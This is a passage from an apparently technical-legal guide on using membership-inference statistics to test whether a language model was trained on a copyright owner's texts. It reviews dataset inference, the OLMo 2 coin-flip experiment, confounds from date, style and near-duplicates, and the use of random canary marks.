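A low score is poor evidence that the developer did not use a passage, partly because small differences in wording can affect the result. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data and replaced 5 per cent of their tokens with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of texts that were not in the training data, the loss test flagged only 2.5 per cent of the altered scientific papers and 2.3 per cent of the altered Wikipedia articles. An examiner who tests a revised edition could therefore fail to detect that the developer used an earlier one.

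A high score is more informative if the examiner has compared the passage with suitable non-members. Suppose a 250-token passage from a novel scores higher than 999 similar passages that the developer could not have used. The p-value is 1/1,000, which would be strong evidence even though the test misses most members. On its own, this result would support only the conclusion that the training data probably contained the passage or something very like it. Combining scores from many passages could support a finding about the novel as a whole.

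## From sequences to a finding on a document or a collection

An examiner who has a whole novel can score many passages and average the scores. Each score may be nearly useless alone, but averaging tends to cancel random errors while preserving a small effect of training. Averaging helps less when the errors are similar across passages.

### Adding up weak scores

Let *d* be the difference between the average scores of members and non-members, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how much they vary). If an examiner averages *k* independent scores, the difference stays the same, but the standard deviation of the average is the original one divided by √k. The signal is then d√k, so 64 passages give eight times the signal of one.

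Passages from the same book are not independent. An author who writes predictable prose in chapter 1 probably does so in chapter 20, which raises all the scores whether or not the developer used the book. If *r* is the correlation between the scores of any two passages, the combined signal is:

D = d√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

The denominator comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent scores cuts the variance to 1/k that of a single score, but averaging correlated scores cuts it only to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

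The 100,000-word novel from the earlier example fills about 64 sequences. If d = 0.1 and r = 0, the combined signal is 0.1 × √64 = 0.8. If r = 0.05 instead, the denominator is √4.15, or 2.04, and the signal drops to 0.39. If the examiner then tests 100 independent books of this kind, the signal rises tenfold to 3.9. The table converts these signals into error rates, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

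| Evidence | Combined signal | AUC | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 64 passages, r = 0 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 64 passages, r = 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 3% |
| 100 independent books, r = 0.05 within each | 3.9 | 0.997 | 95% |

Correlation also limits the signal from one book. As k grows, D approaches d/√r, which is 0.45 in this example, so a book of any length would give a signal of less than half a standard deviation. Adding books helps more, provided they are independent. If the scores of the 100 books were also correlated at 0.05, the signal would be 1.6 instead of 3.9.

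Averaging strengthens a bias just as it strengthens a real effect. If the disputed books are easier to predict than the comparison books by the same 0.1 standard deviations per passage, but for some reason unrelated to training, then 100 books that were not used in training will also produce a signal of 3.9.

### A classifier for whole documents

Meeus and colleagues, who introduced the document-level task in 2023, found that simple combinations of sequence scores did not work. They took 40 passages of 128 tokens from each document and averaged their scores or counted how many passed a threshold. No test had an AUC above 0.56 for books or 0.57 for academic papers.

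They therefore designed a method that keeps more detail about the individual tokens. They tried it on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with public training data. It has four steps:

1. **Query the model.** A program cuts the document into consecutive pieces, for example of 128 tokens, and records the probability p that the model gives to each actual token. It also records p_max, the highest probability that the model gives to any token at that position.
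2. **Adjust for rarity.** The program calculates [1 − (p_max − p)] / f, where f is the token's share of all the tokens in a reference set. In a sentence from *The Brothers Karamazov*, the model gave "rumors" a probability of 0.088 and its top candidate 0.183, so the numerator is 0.905. If "rumors" made up one token in 100,000, the adjusted value would be 90,500.
3. **Build document features.** The program takes the negative logarithm of every adjusted value, sorts the results into 1,000 bins and records the share of the document's tokens in each bin.
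4. **Train a classifier.** A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, learns from documents of known status which patterns of shares go with membership.

Meeus and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,600 documents and tested it on another 400, rotating the groups five times. The AUCs, quoted earlier, were 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method detected 18.75 per cent of the member books and 5.9 per cent of the member papers. The AUC for books was 0.62 when the examiner had only 100 tokens and 0.83 with 25,000. Replacing the 1,000 bins with a few summary statistics, such as the mean and some percentiles, lowered the full-book AUC from 0.856 to 0.620.

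These figures probably overstate how well the method detects whether a book was used in training. In their later review, Meeus and colleagues separated member from non-member Gutenberg books with an AUC of 0.97 using only the words in the books, without the language model, and still reached 0.89 after removing the first and last tenth of each book. The adjustment in step 2 could allow the same differences to affect the results. Its numerator lies between 0 and 1, whereas word frequencies differ by factors of thousands, so the bins largely reflect how rare a book's words are. The 2023 study is therefore more useful for showing how to set up a document-level test than for estimating how well one works.

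### Dataset inference

*LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, proposed testing a set of texts together. In their main example, a writer suspects that a developer trained on her published books. She gives a neutral examiner passages from the books, called the suspect set, and comparable passages that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts.

The examiner splits both sets in half. For each passage in the first halves, a program calculates 52 membership scores, including the loss, zlib and Min-K% scores and comparisons with altered versions of the text. The examiner then fits a linear regression to find which scores best separate the published passages from the unpublished ones. The regression is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text that Maini and colleagues tried.

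The examiner runs the test on the second halves. The program uses the regression weights to give each passage one number, and a t-test compares the averages of the two sets to produce a p-value. Because the regression did not use the second halves to choose the weights, chance patterns in the first halves cannot produce a positive result.

Maini and colleagues tested the largest Pythia model on 20 subsets of the Pile, generally comparing 1,000 training texts with 1,000 unused texts from each. They counted a p-value below 0.1 as a positive result. The p-value was below 0.001 for 19 subsets and 0.01 for the other. About 100 texts were enough for a positive result on more than half of the subsets. When both sets consisted of unused texts, the p-value never fell below 0.1.

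The p-values for unused texts were mostly close to 1, partly because Maini and colleagues repeated the test on ten random splits and combined the results with a cautious formula, under which ten p-values of 0.5 give a combined value of 0.999. They also tried six ways of treating extreme scores, and two wrongly flagged unused documents from Books3. A claimant's expert would therefore need to choose the treatment before seeing the results.

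### Finding texts for comparison

A set of private texts that matches the published ones is hard to find. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that the comparison can easily go wrong even with a single author. They collected posts by one blogger, shuffled them and divided them into three groups. They trained a Pythia model on one group, then ran dataset inference on the other two, treating one as the suspect set. Neither of these two groups was in the model's training data, but the test wrongly identified the suspect posts as training data. The p-value was 0.002 with five sequences per post and below 0.001 with ten or more.

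Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so two random groups of posts still differ slightly. Correlation makes the problem worse, because the t-test treats all the sequences as independent even though 25 sequences from one post share its subject. If their scores have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the post's average is 2.2 times what the test assumes. A novelist who supplied 1,000 passages from three novels could get a false positive in the same way, because the test would treat the passages as independent.

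As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the comparison texts. They trained a text generator on some of the author's snippets and had it write new endings for the others. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the comparison set. Because the two sets can differ in style, the examiner trains one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the membership scores. Only the improvement of the second classifier over the first counts as evidence of training. In their experiments, this method detected the training sets with few false positives.

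Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, had less success when they limited each set to 2,000 documents. Across four subsets of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, the synthetic method made 12 of 32 decisions correctly and never detected the documents the models had trained on. They attribute this to the generator having too little text to learn from. Ordinary dataset inference, which used genuine unused documents for comparison, made 28 of 32 decisions correctly. Few individual authors have written 2,000 documents, so the synthetic method is currently least useful to individual claimants, who have the greatest need for it.

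### Accuracy at different lengths

Maini and colleagues reported p-values, which do not show how often the test would be right across many collections. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to measure this at several lengths of text. It combined ten membership scores for each passage, then compared all the passages in a document or collection with passages from known non-members. The table shows the AUCs for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using members and non-members from the same subsets of the Pile.

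| Unit tested | Scientific papers (arXiv) | Wikipedia | Hacker News (discussion threads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Passage of up to 2,048 tokens | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

An AUC of 0.528 for a passage corresponds to a d of about 0.1, the value in the worked example. Document-level tests did best on scientific papers, which averaged about 14,000 tokens. Wikipedia articles averaged only about 730 tokens, so most had just one passage to score.

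Large collections did not always help. The AUC was 0.551 for 500 court opinions and 0.497 for 500 code files. Puerto and colleagues found that aggregation needs a passage AUC above about 0.51. Collection AUCs ranged from 0.5 to 0.65 when the passage AUC was 0.51, and from 0.6 to 0.9 when it was 0.53.

The collection results are also less certain than those for single passages. Puerto and colleagues had only about 4,800 unused scientific papers, so the 1,000 non-member collections they drew from them shared many papers. Their results therefore do not show how the test would perform on the catalogues of 1,000 unrelated publishers. For Hacker News, the AUC varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

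Texts from a later stage of training were much easier to detect. Puerto and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia further, with four passes over a small set of Wikipedia articles. The AUC rose to 0.997 for collections of 500 articles and exceeded 0.9 with only 100.

### The OLMo 2 coin-flip experiment

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which reports an experiment in which a coin flip decided which documents became members of the training set. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 publishes its training data and methods, including the order in which the model received the data.

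AI2 had trained the model on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2 per cent of the training sequences with their own documents. The model from AI2's original run was therefore an almost perfect reference model, since it had gone through nearly the same training without those documents.

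They assembled 7,814 pairs, mostly of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally easy for the starting model to predict. A coin flip determined which one went into the training data (the "member"). The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the member appeared once. For these, they had searched AI2's training data and removed candidates that shared a run of 40 or more words with it.

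For each document, the team calculated the gain, which is the average log probability per token under the new model minus the same figure under AI2's model. They then subtracted the gain of the unused partner from the gain of the member:

effect = average of [gain(member) − gain(partner)]

On average, training on a document once had a measurable effect of 0.0221, making its tokens about 2.2 per cent more probable than they would have been without that training. The member had the larger gain in 85.4 per cent of pairs.

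The trace was rarely strong enough to identify a particular document. With the gain as the score, the AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than their average of 0.0221. Training raised most members' scores a little, but few rose above the scores of the highest-scoring non-members.

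Adjusting each score for the variation among the document's tokens raised the detection rate to 8.8 per cent. With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted score detected 52.0 per cent of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers.

Evidence from several documents added up quickly. Banaei and colleagues estimated how many pairs a test would need for 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect real use four times out of five, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Such a test needs a combined signal of about 2.49. One pair supplies 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.71, and the signal grows with the square root of the number of pairs:

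n = (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

Thirteen pairs are therefore enough. The table shows how the results depend on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2's run with identical data order, without the documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| AI2's run with the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
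| AI2's model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

Without a reference model, the AUC was 0.519 for the loss score and 0.527 for Min-K%. A claimant suing a commercial developer could rarely get a better reference model than the one in the third row.

A claimant would also lack partners chosen at random, which is a more serious problem. The new model had trained on many additional scientific papers, which made it better at predicting papers in general. Unused papers gained 0.0421 per token, almost twice the 0.0232 effect of training on the paper itself. When the team compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials, and adding more papers would have made this false result look stronger.

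Testing more of each document helped only up to a point. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003. The aggregation formula predicts this ceiling when passages from the same document have correlated scores. If novels behave like scientific papers, the owner of a single book cannot turn weak evidence into strong evidence by testing every page.

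An owner may also lose part of the signal by testing a different version of the text from the one the developer used. For 271 papers, the developer's version came from the authors' typesetting files. When the team scored text taken from the PDFs instead, the effect was about 35 per cent as large. A publisher testing its own e-book against a model trained on a scanned copy might face a similar loss.

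Repetition made documents easier to detect, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test detected 6 per cent of papers inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent at four copies and 79 per cent at eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at most levels of repetition, but they suggest that a widely copied book is a better candidate for testing than an obscure one.

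The model also lost much of each trace as training continued. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect, but they were about as detectable at the end as documents inserted later, because the early updates changed the model more.

Most commercial models go through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full post-training procedure to both the new model and the reference. About 89 per cent of the average effect remained, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The effects on individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32, so the documents that stood out in the base model often did not stand out in the assistant.

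The experiment covers one model with a billion parameters and one stage of its training. Larger models, or documents from the initial 4 trillion tokens, could give different results. Every inserted document began at the start of a training sequence, and the team later scored it in the same position, which favours detection. The team also added the collection-level tests after setting its original plan. It needed thirteen pairs under these nearly ideal conditions, and a real audit could need far more.

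### Listing the suspected documents

A copyright owner with a catalogue wants to know which works the developer used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) describes a method that gives a result for each document, a result for the collection and a list of suspected documents.

The examiner cuts every document into chunks and calculates several membership scores for each chunk. A logistic regression combines these scores into one, using weights fitted on documents whose membership status the examiner already knows. A claimant might need the developer's cooperation to obtain such documents. The examiner then compares each chunk with chunks from known non-members to get a p-value.

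Next, the examiner combines the J chunk p-values of a document using a method called Cauchy combination:

T = (1/J) × Σ cot(π × pⱼ)

The cotangent turns very small p-values into very large numbers. A p-value of 0.001 becomes about 318, while 0.2 becomes 1.4 and 0.5 becomes zero. Suppose a paper has eight chunks, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. Its T is about 40. If all eight chunks of another paper have p-values of 0.2, its T is only 1.4, even though its average p-value is lower. The method suits documents in which training left a strong trace in only a few passages. This is also a weakness for a copyright claim, because the one passage with a strong trace may be a famous quotation that the developer got from another source.

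T must still be converted to a p-value for the document, because chunks of the same document are correlated. The examiner calculates T for a separate set of non-member documents, counts how many score at least as high as the disputed one, and applies the formula used for the disputed novel in the earlier example. This calibration keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level however strongly the chunks are correlated, provided that the non-members are comparable to the disputed document.

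To produce the list, Niu and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The examiner sorts the m document p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank R for which:

p₍R₎ ≤ (R/m) × q

All documents up to rank R go on the list, and q caps the expected share of false entries. Suppose a publisher tests ten books with q set to 0.10. The p-value limits for successive ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.013, 0.026 and 0.07 and the rest exceed 0.10, the first three books go on the list.

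The 10 per cent limit applies to the average over many audits, so a single list may contain a larger share of false entries, or none. The number of known non-members limits how small a p-value can be. With 99 non-members, the minimum is 0.01. If the publisher tests 100 books with q still at 0.10, the procedure will therefore list either at least ten books or none.

To test the collection as a whole, Niu and colleagues use an energy test, which compares the full distribution of its document scores with that of known non-members. The test can detect a few unusually high scores that barely change the average. But it also detects any other difference between the distributions, including lower scores in the disputed collection, so the examiner would also have to check whether the disputed collection's scores are higher.

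The table gives the results of three case studies. The last column shows the share of used documents that the procedure listed when half the documents in the collection were members and q was 0.10.

| Documents | Model and training | AUC | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Members listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pythia 6.9B, initial training | 0.755 | 15.6% | Under 10% |
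| Cosmopedia (machine-written educational texts) | Pythia 2.8B, ten further passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | Under a third |
| HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers) | Llama 3.2 3B, two further passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | About 75% |

For the scientific papers, Cauchy combination detected about twice as many members at the 1 per cent rate as averaging the chunk scores, which caught 7.4 per cent. The two methods had almost the same overall AUC. Even when every paper in the collection was a member, the list included only 11 to 13 per cent of them. Two other case studies may have worked better because both involved repeated training on a small dataset. A fourth used passages from 165 books, but the members had appeared by 2021 and the non-members in 2023, so differences in age could affect the comparison.

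In the main tests, the average share of false entries stayed below 10 per cent in all three case studies. It rose above 10 per cent in one check on the medical records, where Niu and colleagues included more long answers among the known non-members and only a tenth of the disputed records were members. The promised error rate therefore depends on the examiner's choice of comparison documents, and an opposing expert could challenge that choice.

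### Collections with used and unused works

A collection can test positive even if the developer used only some of its works. In the scientific-paper study, when half the papers were in the training data, the energy test detected about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But the list for a collection of 100 would typically have included fewer than five of the 50 papers used. Puerto and colleagues saw the same problem with a model trained on question-answering data. Their test still classified a set of 20 questions as used when 20 per cent of them were not in the training data.

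Suppose a publisher owns 100 separately registered novels and gets similar results. It would have strong evidence that the developer used some of them, but could name only about four. In the United States, it would still need evidence of copying for each of the others. The problem is worse when the novels belong to different authors, because no author can rely on evidence that may concern only the others' books.

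The publisher could divide the catalogue and test each author or series separately. But smaller groups give weaker signals, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If the publisher tested 20 groups that the developer had never used, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it should expect one to test positive by chance.

Evidence about how the developer obtained the works can sometimes link a positive result for a collection to the individual works in it. If the 100 novels were available digitally only as a single pirated archive, a positive result for the collection would be evidence about each novel. The developer might still have filtered out some of the books before training, although downloading the archive would itself have copied all of them.

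## Other explanations for a high score

A high score is evidence of training only if the score would have been unlikely without that training. A novel might also score highly because it is older than the comparison books, because many websites quote it, or because the developer trained on a closely related text. These explanations apply to catalogues as well as single passages.

### The argument that membership tests cannot prove use

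Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can prove that a developer used it. Their argument concerns the false-positive rate. A court would want to know how often the test accuses developers who did not use the text. To find out, an examiner would need many models like the accused one, trained in the same way on the same data but without the disputed text:

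false-positive rate = P(positive result | a model trained in the same way without the text)

Hayes and colleagues could estimate this because they trained thousands of small models themselves. Outsiders do not know what data a commercial developer used or exactly how it trained its model. Even if they did, training more models like it would be far too expensive.

Examiners instead take the one model they have and run the test on other texts that the developer could not have used. The error rate on those texts can differ from the error rate for the disputed text. Suppose that, without training on the disputed text, chance events in training would give it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, while every comparison text would always have a loss of 1. A test that counts any loss below 0.5 as positive would give a false positive for the disputed text half the time, but the error rate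 measured on the comparison texts would be zero, however many were tested.

The p-value calculation described earlier avoids this difficulty, but only if the disputed text is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the comparison texts. In that case, an unusually predictable text is no more likely to be the disputed text than any one of the comparison texts. An examiner therefore needs to find suitable comparison texts, and Zhang and colleagues consider three sources: later publications, texts from around the end of data collection, and unpublished drafts.

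### Differences in date and style

Developers usually announce a cut-off date, after which they say they added no new data. Many studies therefore use text published later as non-members and compare it with older text that the developer probably used. The two groups then differ in age as well as in membership.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built simple classifiers that used only the texts and never queried a language model. Some counted words, some searched for dates and others looked for rare words that were more common in one group. On eight published test sets, seven of text and one of captioned images, the classifiers outperformed the best reported membership tests. The table shows five of the text sets. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the last three from published descriptions, so those comparisons are approximate.

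| Texts | Measure | Best membership test | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events | Members detected at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Copyrighted books | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier years against one later month | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
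| Scientific papers, one month on each side of the cut-off | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Wikipedia members described events before 2017 and the non-members described events from 2023 onwards. A program that checked only the latest date mentioned in each text found 52.3 per cent of the members, more than the best membership test. For the scientific papers in the fourth row, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6 per cent of the members with no false positives.

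Differences in style can be harder to notice. Das and colleagues still reported an AUC of 0.803 on the copyrighted books from Shi and colleagues' 2023 study when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test sets. In their review, Meeus and colleagues found that one clue was the formatting of contractions such as "didn't".

The review also explains why word counts could separate members from non-members among the Project Gutenberg books in the same researchers' 2023 data. They had tried to prevent a date effect by choosing members and non-members with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had put the non-members online later, and its standard notices at the beginning and end of each file had changed by then. The main text of the books also differed in details such as the old spelling "mediæval".

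Given these findings, the published accuracy figures cannot show how much of the result came from training, though the membership tests may also have detected something besides age and style. An expert in a lawsuit can run the same check by training a word-count classifier on the disputed and comparison texts. The comparison is suspect if the classifier can tell them apart, but a more sophisticated classifier might still find a difference that this one misses.

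Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off removes much of the difference. Meeus and colleagues tried this with scientific papers from February and March 2023, on either side of OpenLLaMA's cut-off. Their word-count classifier fell to an AUC of 0.534, and the membership tests were also close to chance. But Das and colleagues found that some differences remained. Terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, were about 25 times as likely to appear in the March papers.

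Zhang and colleagues add that a developer may have collected a source long before the announced cut-off, so the most recent texts from that source might not be in the training data. Some developers also add data after the cut-off, so the supposed non-members may be members. This method could suit a newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a month, but a novelist is unlikely to have published anything close to the cut-off, and the method cannot test older books.

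### Drafts and the effects of publication

Maini and colleagues suggested comparing a published text with the author's unpublished drafts, which share its subject and much of its style. But editing before publication may make the final version easier to predict than the drafts. Zhang and colleagues raise the more fundamental problem that publishing a text changes what other people write.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have published *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A model trained only on Wikipedia and other freely licensed material, with no excerpts from the novels, would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne". A fair comparison would require rewriting every reference to Harry Potter on the web and retraining the model.

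The same objection applies to evidence that a chatbot can summarise a book. Authors who sued OpenAI relied on such summaries, but ChatGPT could have produced them from reviews and Wikipedia.

The objection is stronger for Harry Potter, which thousands of people have written about, than for a specialist manual that may have prompted almost no discussion. An examiner can choose passages without famous names or phrases and search the web for quotations from them. These steps make other explanations less likely, but they do not produce an exact false-positive rate, because the examiner cannot search the developer's undisclosed data. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that such a test is not a proof in the statistical sense, but it can still be evidence if the expert states and supports the assumptions.

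### The study of O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) shows how hard it is to remove these doubts. The study examined whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher founded by co-author Tim O'Reilly. Each book had a free preview, made up of the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four. Only paying customers could read the rest.

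The study used DE-COP, a multiple-choice test. The researchers divided the books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words and had another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each one three times. They then asked the OpenAI model which of the four versions came word for word from the book. They repeated every question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models sometimes favour a particular position. A model guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

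GPT-4o chose the original paragraph 78 per cent of the time even for books published after its October 2023 training cut-off. Capable models can often recognise human writing among machine paraphrases, so a high success rate on its own is weak evidence that a book was in the training data. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore averaged the success rates for each book and measured how well those averages distinguished books published before the cut-off from those published after it.

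| Model | AUC, paywalled text | 95% confidence interval | AUC, free previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.60–0.96 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.28–0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.64 |

Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly text, though they called the finding preliminary. They noted that all the books were in the pirate library LibGen, a possible source, but acknowledged that users might have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT.

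The figure for GPT-4o is based on only 24 books, 19 older and five newer, because the researchers left out books from 2023, the year of the cut-off, and set two others aside for calibration. These books form 95 pairs of one older and one newer book, and an AUC of 0.82 means that the older book had the higher success rate in about 78 of them. Each newer book appears in a fifth of the pairs, so one unusual title could change the result considerably. The AUC by paragraph was 0.64, with a narrow interval of 0.63 to 0.66, but that interval was calculated as if paragraphs from the same book were independent.

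Rosenblat and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini as the control for date effects. It has the same cut-off as GPT-4o, so they reasoned that a change in language over time should have affected both models. But a less capable model might miss differences in language that GPT-4o can use. The quiz also named each book and its author, and GPT-4o could have learned about the older titles from web pages without seeing the books. The confidence intervals for the two models also overlap widely. Rosenblat and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o Mini may have scored low because it is too small to remember text that OpenAI did use.

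The difference between paywalled and free text is also hard to interpret. Free previews are easier to find online, so Rosenblat and colleagues expected them to score higher. They suggest the previews may be less memorable because they contain more stock phrases, such as "in this chapter". The study gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI used paywalled O'Reilly text, but it does not identify any particular book that OpenAI used.

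### Near-duplicates in the training data

Even a perfectly matched comparison can fail if the training data contained a near-duplicate of the disputed text. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026). They call an article's near-duplicates its family and distinguish four situations, based on whether the training data contained the exact article and whether it contained any of the family.

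An ordinary membership test considers only whether a text is present in or absent from the training data, assuming that no related versions of it are there. It sets its threshold using texts that are absent in every version. In practice, the exact article may be absent while a version from another website is present.

Liu and colleagues took 200 news articles that had near-duplicates and 100 that had none. They further trained 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on varying selections of the articles, then applied LiRA, the likelihood ratio test described earlier. They set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When a near-duplicate was in the training data but the exact article was not, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7 per cent of the time. For articles without near-duplicates, the false-positive rate stayed at about 1 per cent.

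The overall error rate depends on how many unused articles have relatives in the training data. If π is that share, the rate is:

(1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%

If one unused article in ten has a relative in the training data, the test would wrongly identify about 11 per cent of unused articles as training data, although the expert would report an error rate of 1 per cent.

A higher threshold can control the errors, but the test then misses most of the articles that the developer used. The table shows the share of articles that a simpler, loss-based test identified as members. The first threshold allows 5 per cent false positives among articles without relatives in the training data, and the second allows 5 per cent even when relatives are present.

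| Exact article in the training data? | Relatives in the training data? | Ordinary threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | 5% or less |
| No | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| Yes | No | 34% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 17% |

Removing near-duplicates from the training data did not prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues discarded articles that were at least 80 per cent similar to another, measured by shared runs of five tokens, and retrained the models. Related articles below that threshold remained, and they still caused false-positive rates of 92 to 99 per cent at a nominal rate of 5 per cent. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the article caused a rate of only 10 per cent.

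An examiner who knows a document's near-duplicates can include them in the reference models' training data. In one experiment with families of eight near-duplicates, the false-positive rate was 70 per cent when the examiner accounted for one, 19 per cent for two and 6 per cent for four. On the web, an examiner cannot be sure of having found even half of an article's near-duplicates.

Discarding comparison texts that overlap with known training data can cause a different bias by leaving unusual texts in the comparison set. For one version of their Pile test set, Duan and colleagues removed non-members that shared more than 20 per cent of their seven-word runs with the training data. On that version, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier could separate members from non-members with an AUC of 0.73 for scientific papers and 0.86 for computer code, compared with about 0.5 for the original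 random split.

Liu and colleagues recommend that examiners say whether the exact text was in the training data only if they can rule out near-duplicates. Otherwise, examiners can still report that the data contained the text or something very similar. The scores were a much more reliable test of this, with an AUC of 0.98. The models in the main experiment had further training on a small set of news articles, which leaves stronger traces than bulk training, so the error rates for a commercial model could be quite different.

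### When a near-duplicate copies the same work

A copyright claim is about a work, so a test result can support the claim even if the developer trained on a slightly different version of the text. Suppose a newspaper tests an article from its website, but the developer collected it from an aggregator that changed the headline and cut the last paragraph. A positive result would be a false attribution by the standard in Liu and colleagues' study, but the developer still copied most of the newspaper's article. For a news agency whose story appears on 200 websites, a finding about all the versions as a group may be more useful than a finding about one page.

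A high score does not show that the developer used the claimant's work if the score comes from another text that shares some of its wording but was not copied from it. Two reporters may base their articles on the same press release and repeat several of its sentences. If the developer used only one of the articles, the other could still score highly because of the press release's sentences. Legal summaries that quote the same court opinion raise the same problem, which is why Judge Bibas compared the memo questions in *Ross* with both the headnotes and the opinions. An examiner can reduce this risk by testing only passages that the claimant wrote independently.

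Quotation is a harder case because the quoted words belong to the claimant. Meeus and colleagues point out that famous lines from a novel may appear all over the web, so a high score on those lines is weak evidence that the developer had the whole novel. Quotation is a less likely explanation if passages that nobody appears to have quoted also score highly.

When a work is syndicated under license, the developer may have copied it with permission. For example, a magazine might license an essay to a website whose owner is entitled to sell its archive for AI training. A test on the magazine's version could correctly show that the developer used the essay, but not whether the copy was licensed. The claimant may also be a licensee, such as a newspaper that runs an agency story it does not own. The score is the same in all these situations, so the parties need contracts and records of where the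 developer obtained the text.

### How random marks work

An owner can avoid searching for comparison texts by creating them before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The publisher could later calculate the model's loss on the real identifier and on others it might have chosen, then rank them from lowest loss to highest.

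Suppose the owner prepares N equally plausible versions of a mark and publishes one at random. If the developer did not use the marked text, the model contains no information about which version the owner chose. The published version is therefore as likely to rank first as any other, and the chance that it ranks k-th or better is at most:

p = k / N

If one of 1,000 versions was published and the model ranks it first, p = 0.001. If it ranks seventh, p = 0.007. These figures hold for any model, however unusual its predictions, because the owner randomly chose which version to publish. The coin flips in the OLMo 2 experiment served the same purpose, but the researchers also controlled the training.

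The calculation requires the owner to choose the mark at random from versions that are equally likely to be published. An opposing expert would want proof that the owner did not choose it after seeing the model's scores, so the owner should deposit the full list of versions and the chosen mark with a neutral party before publication.

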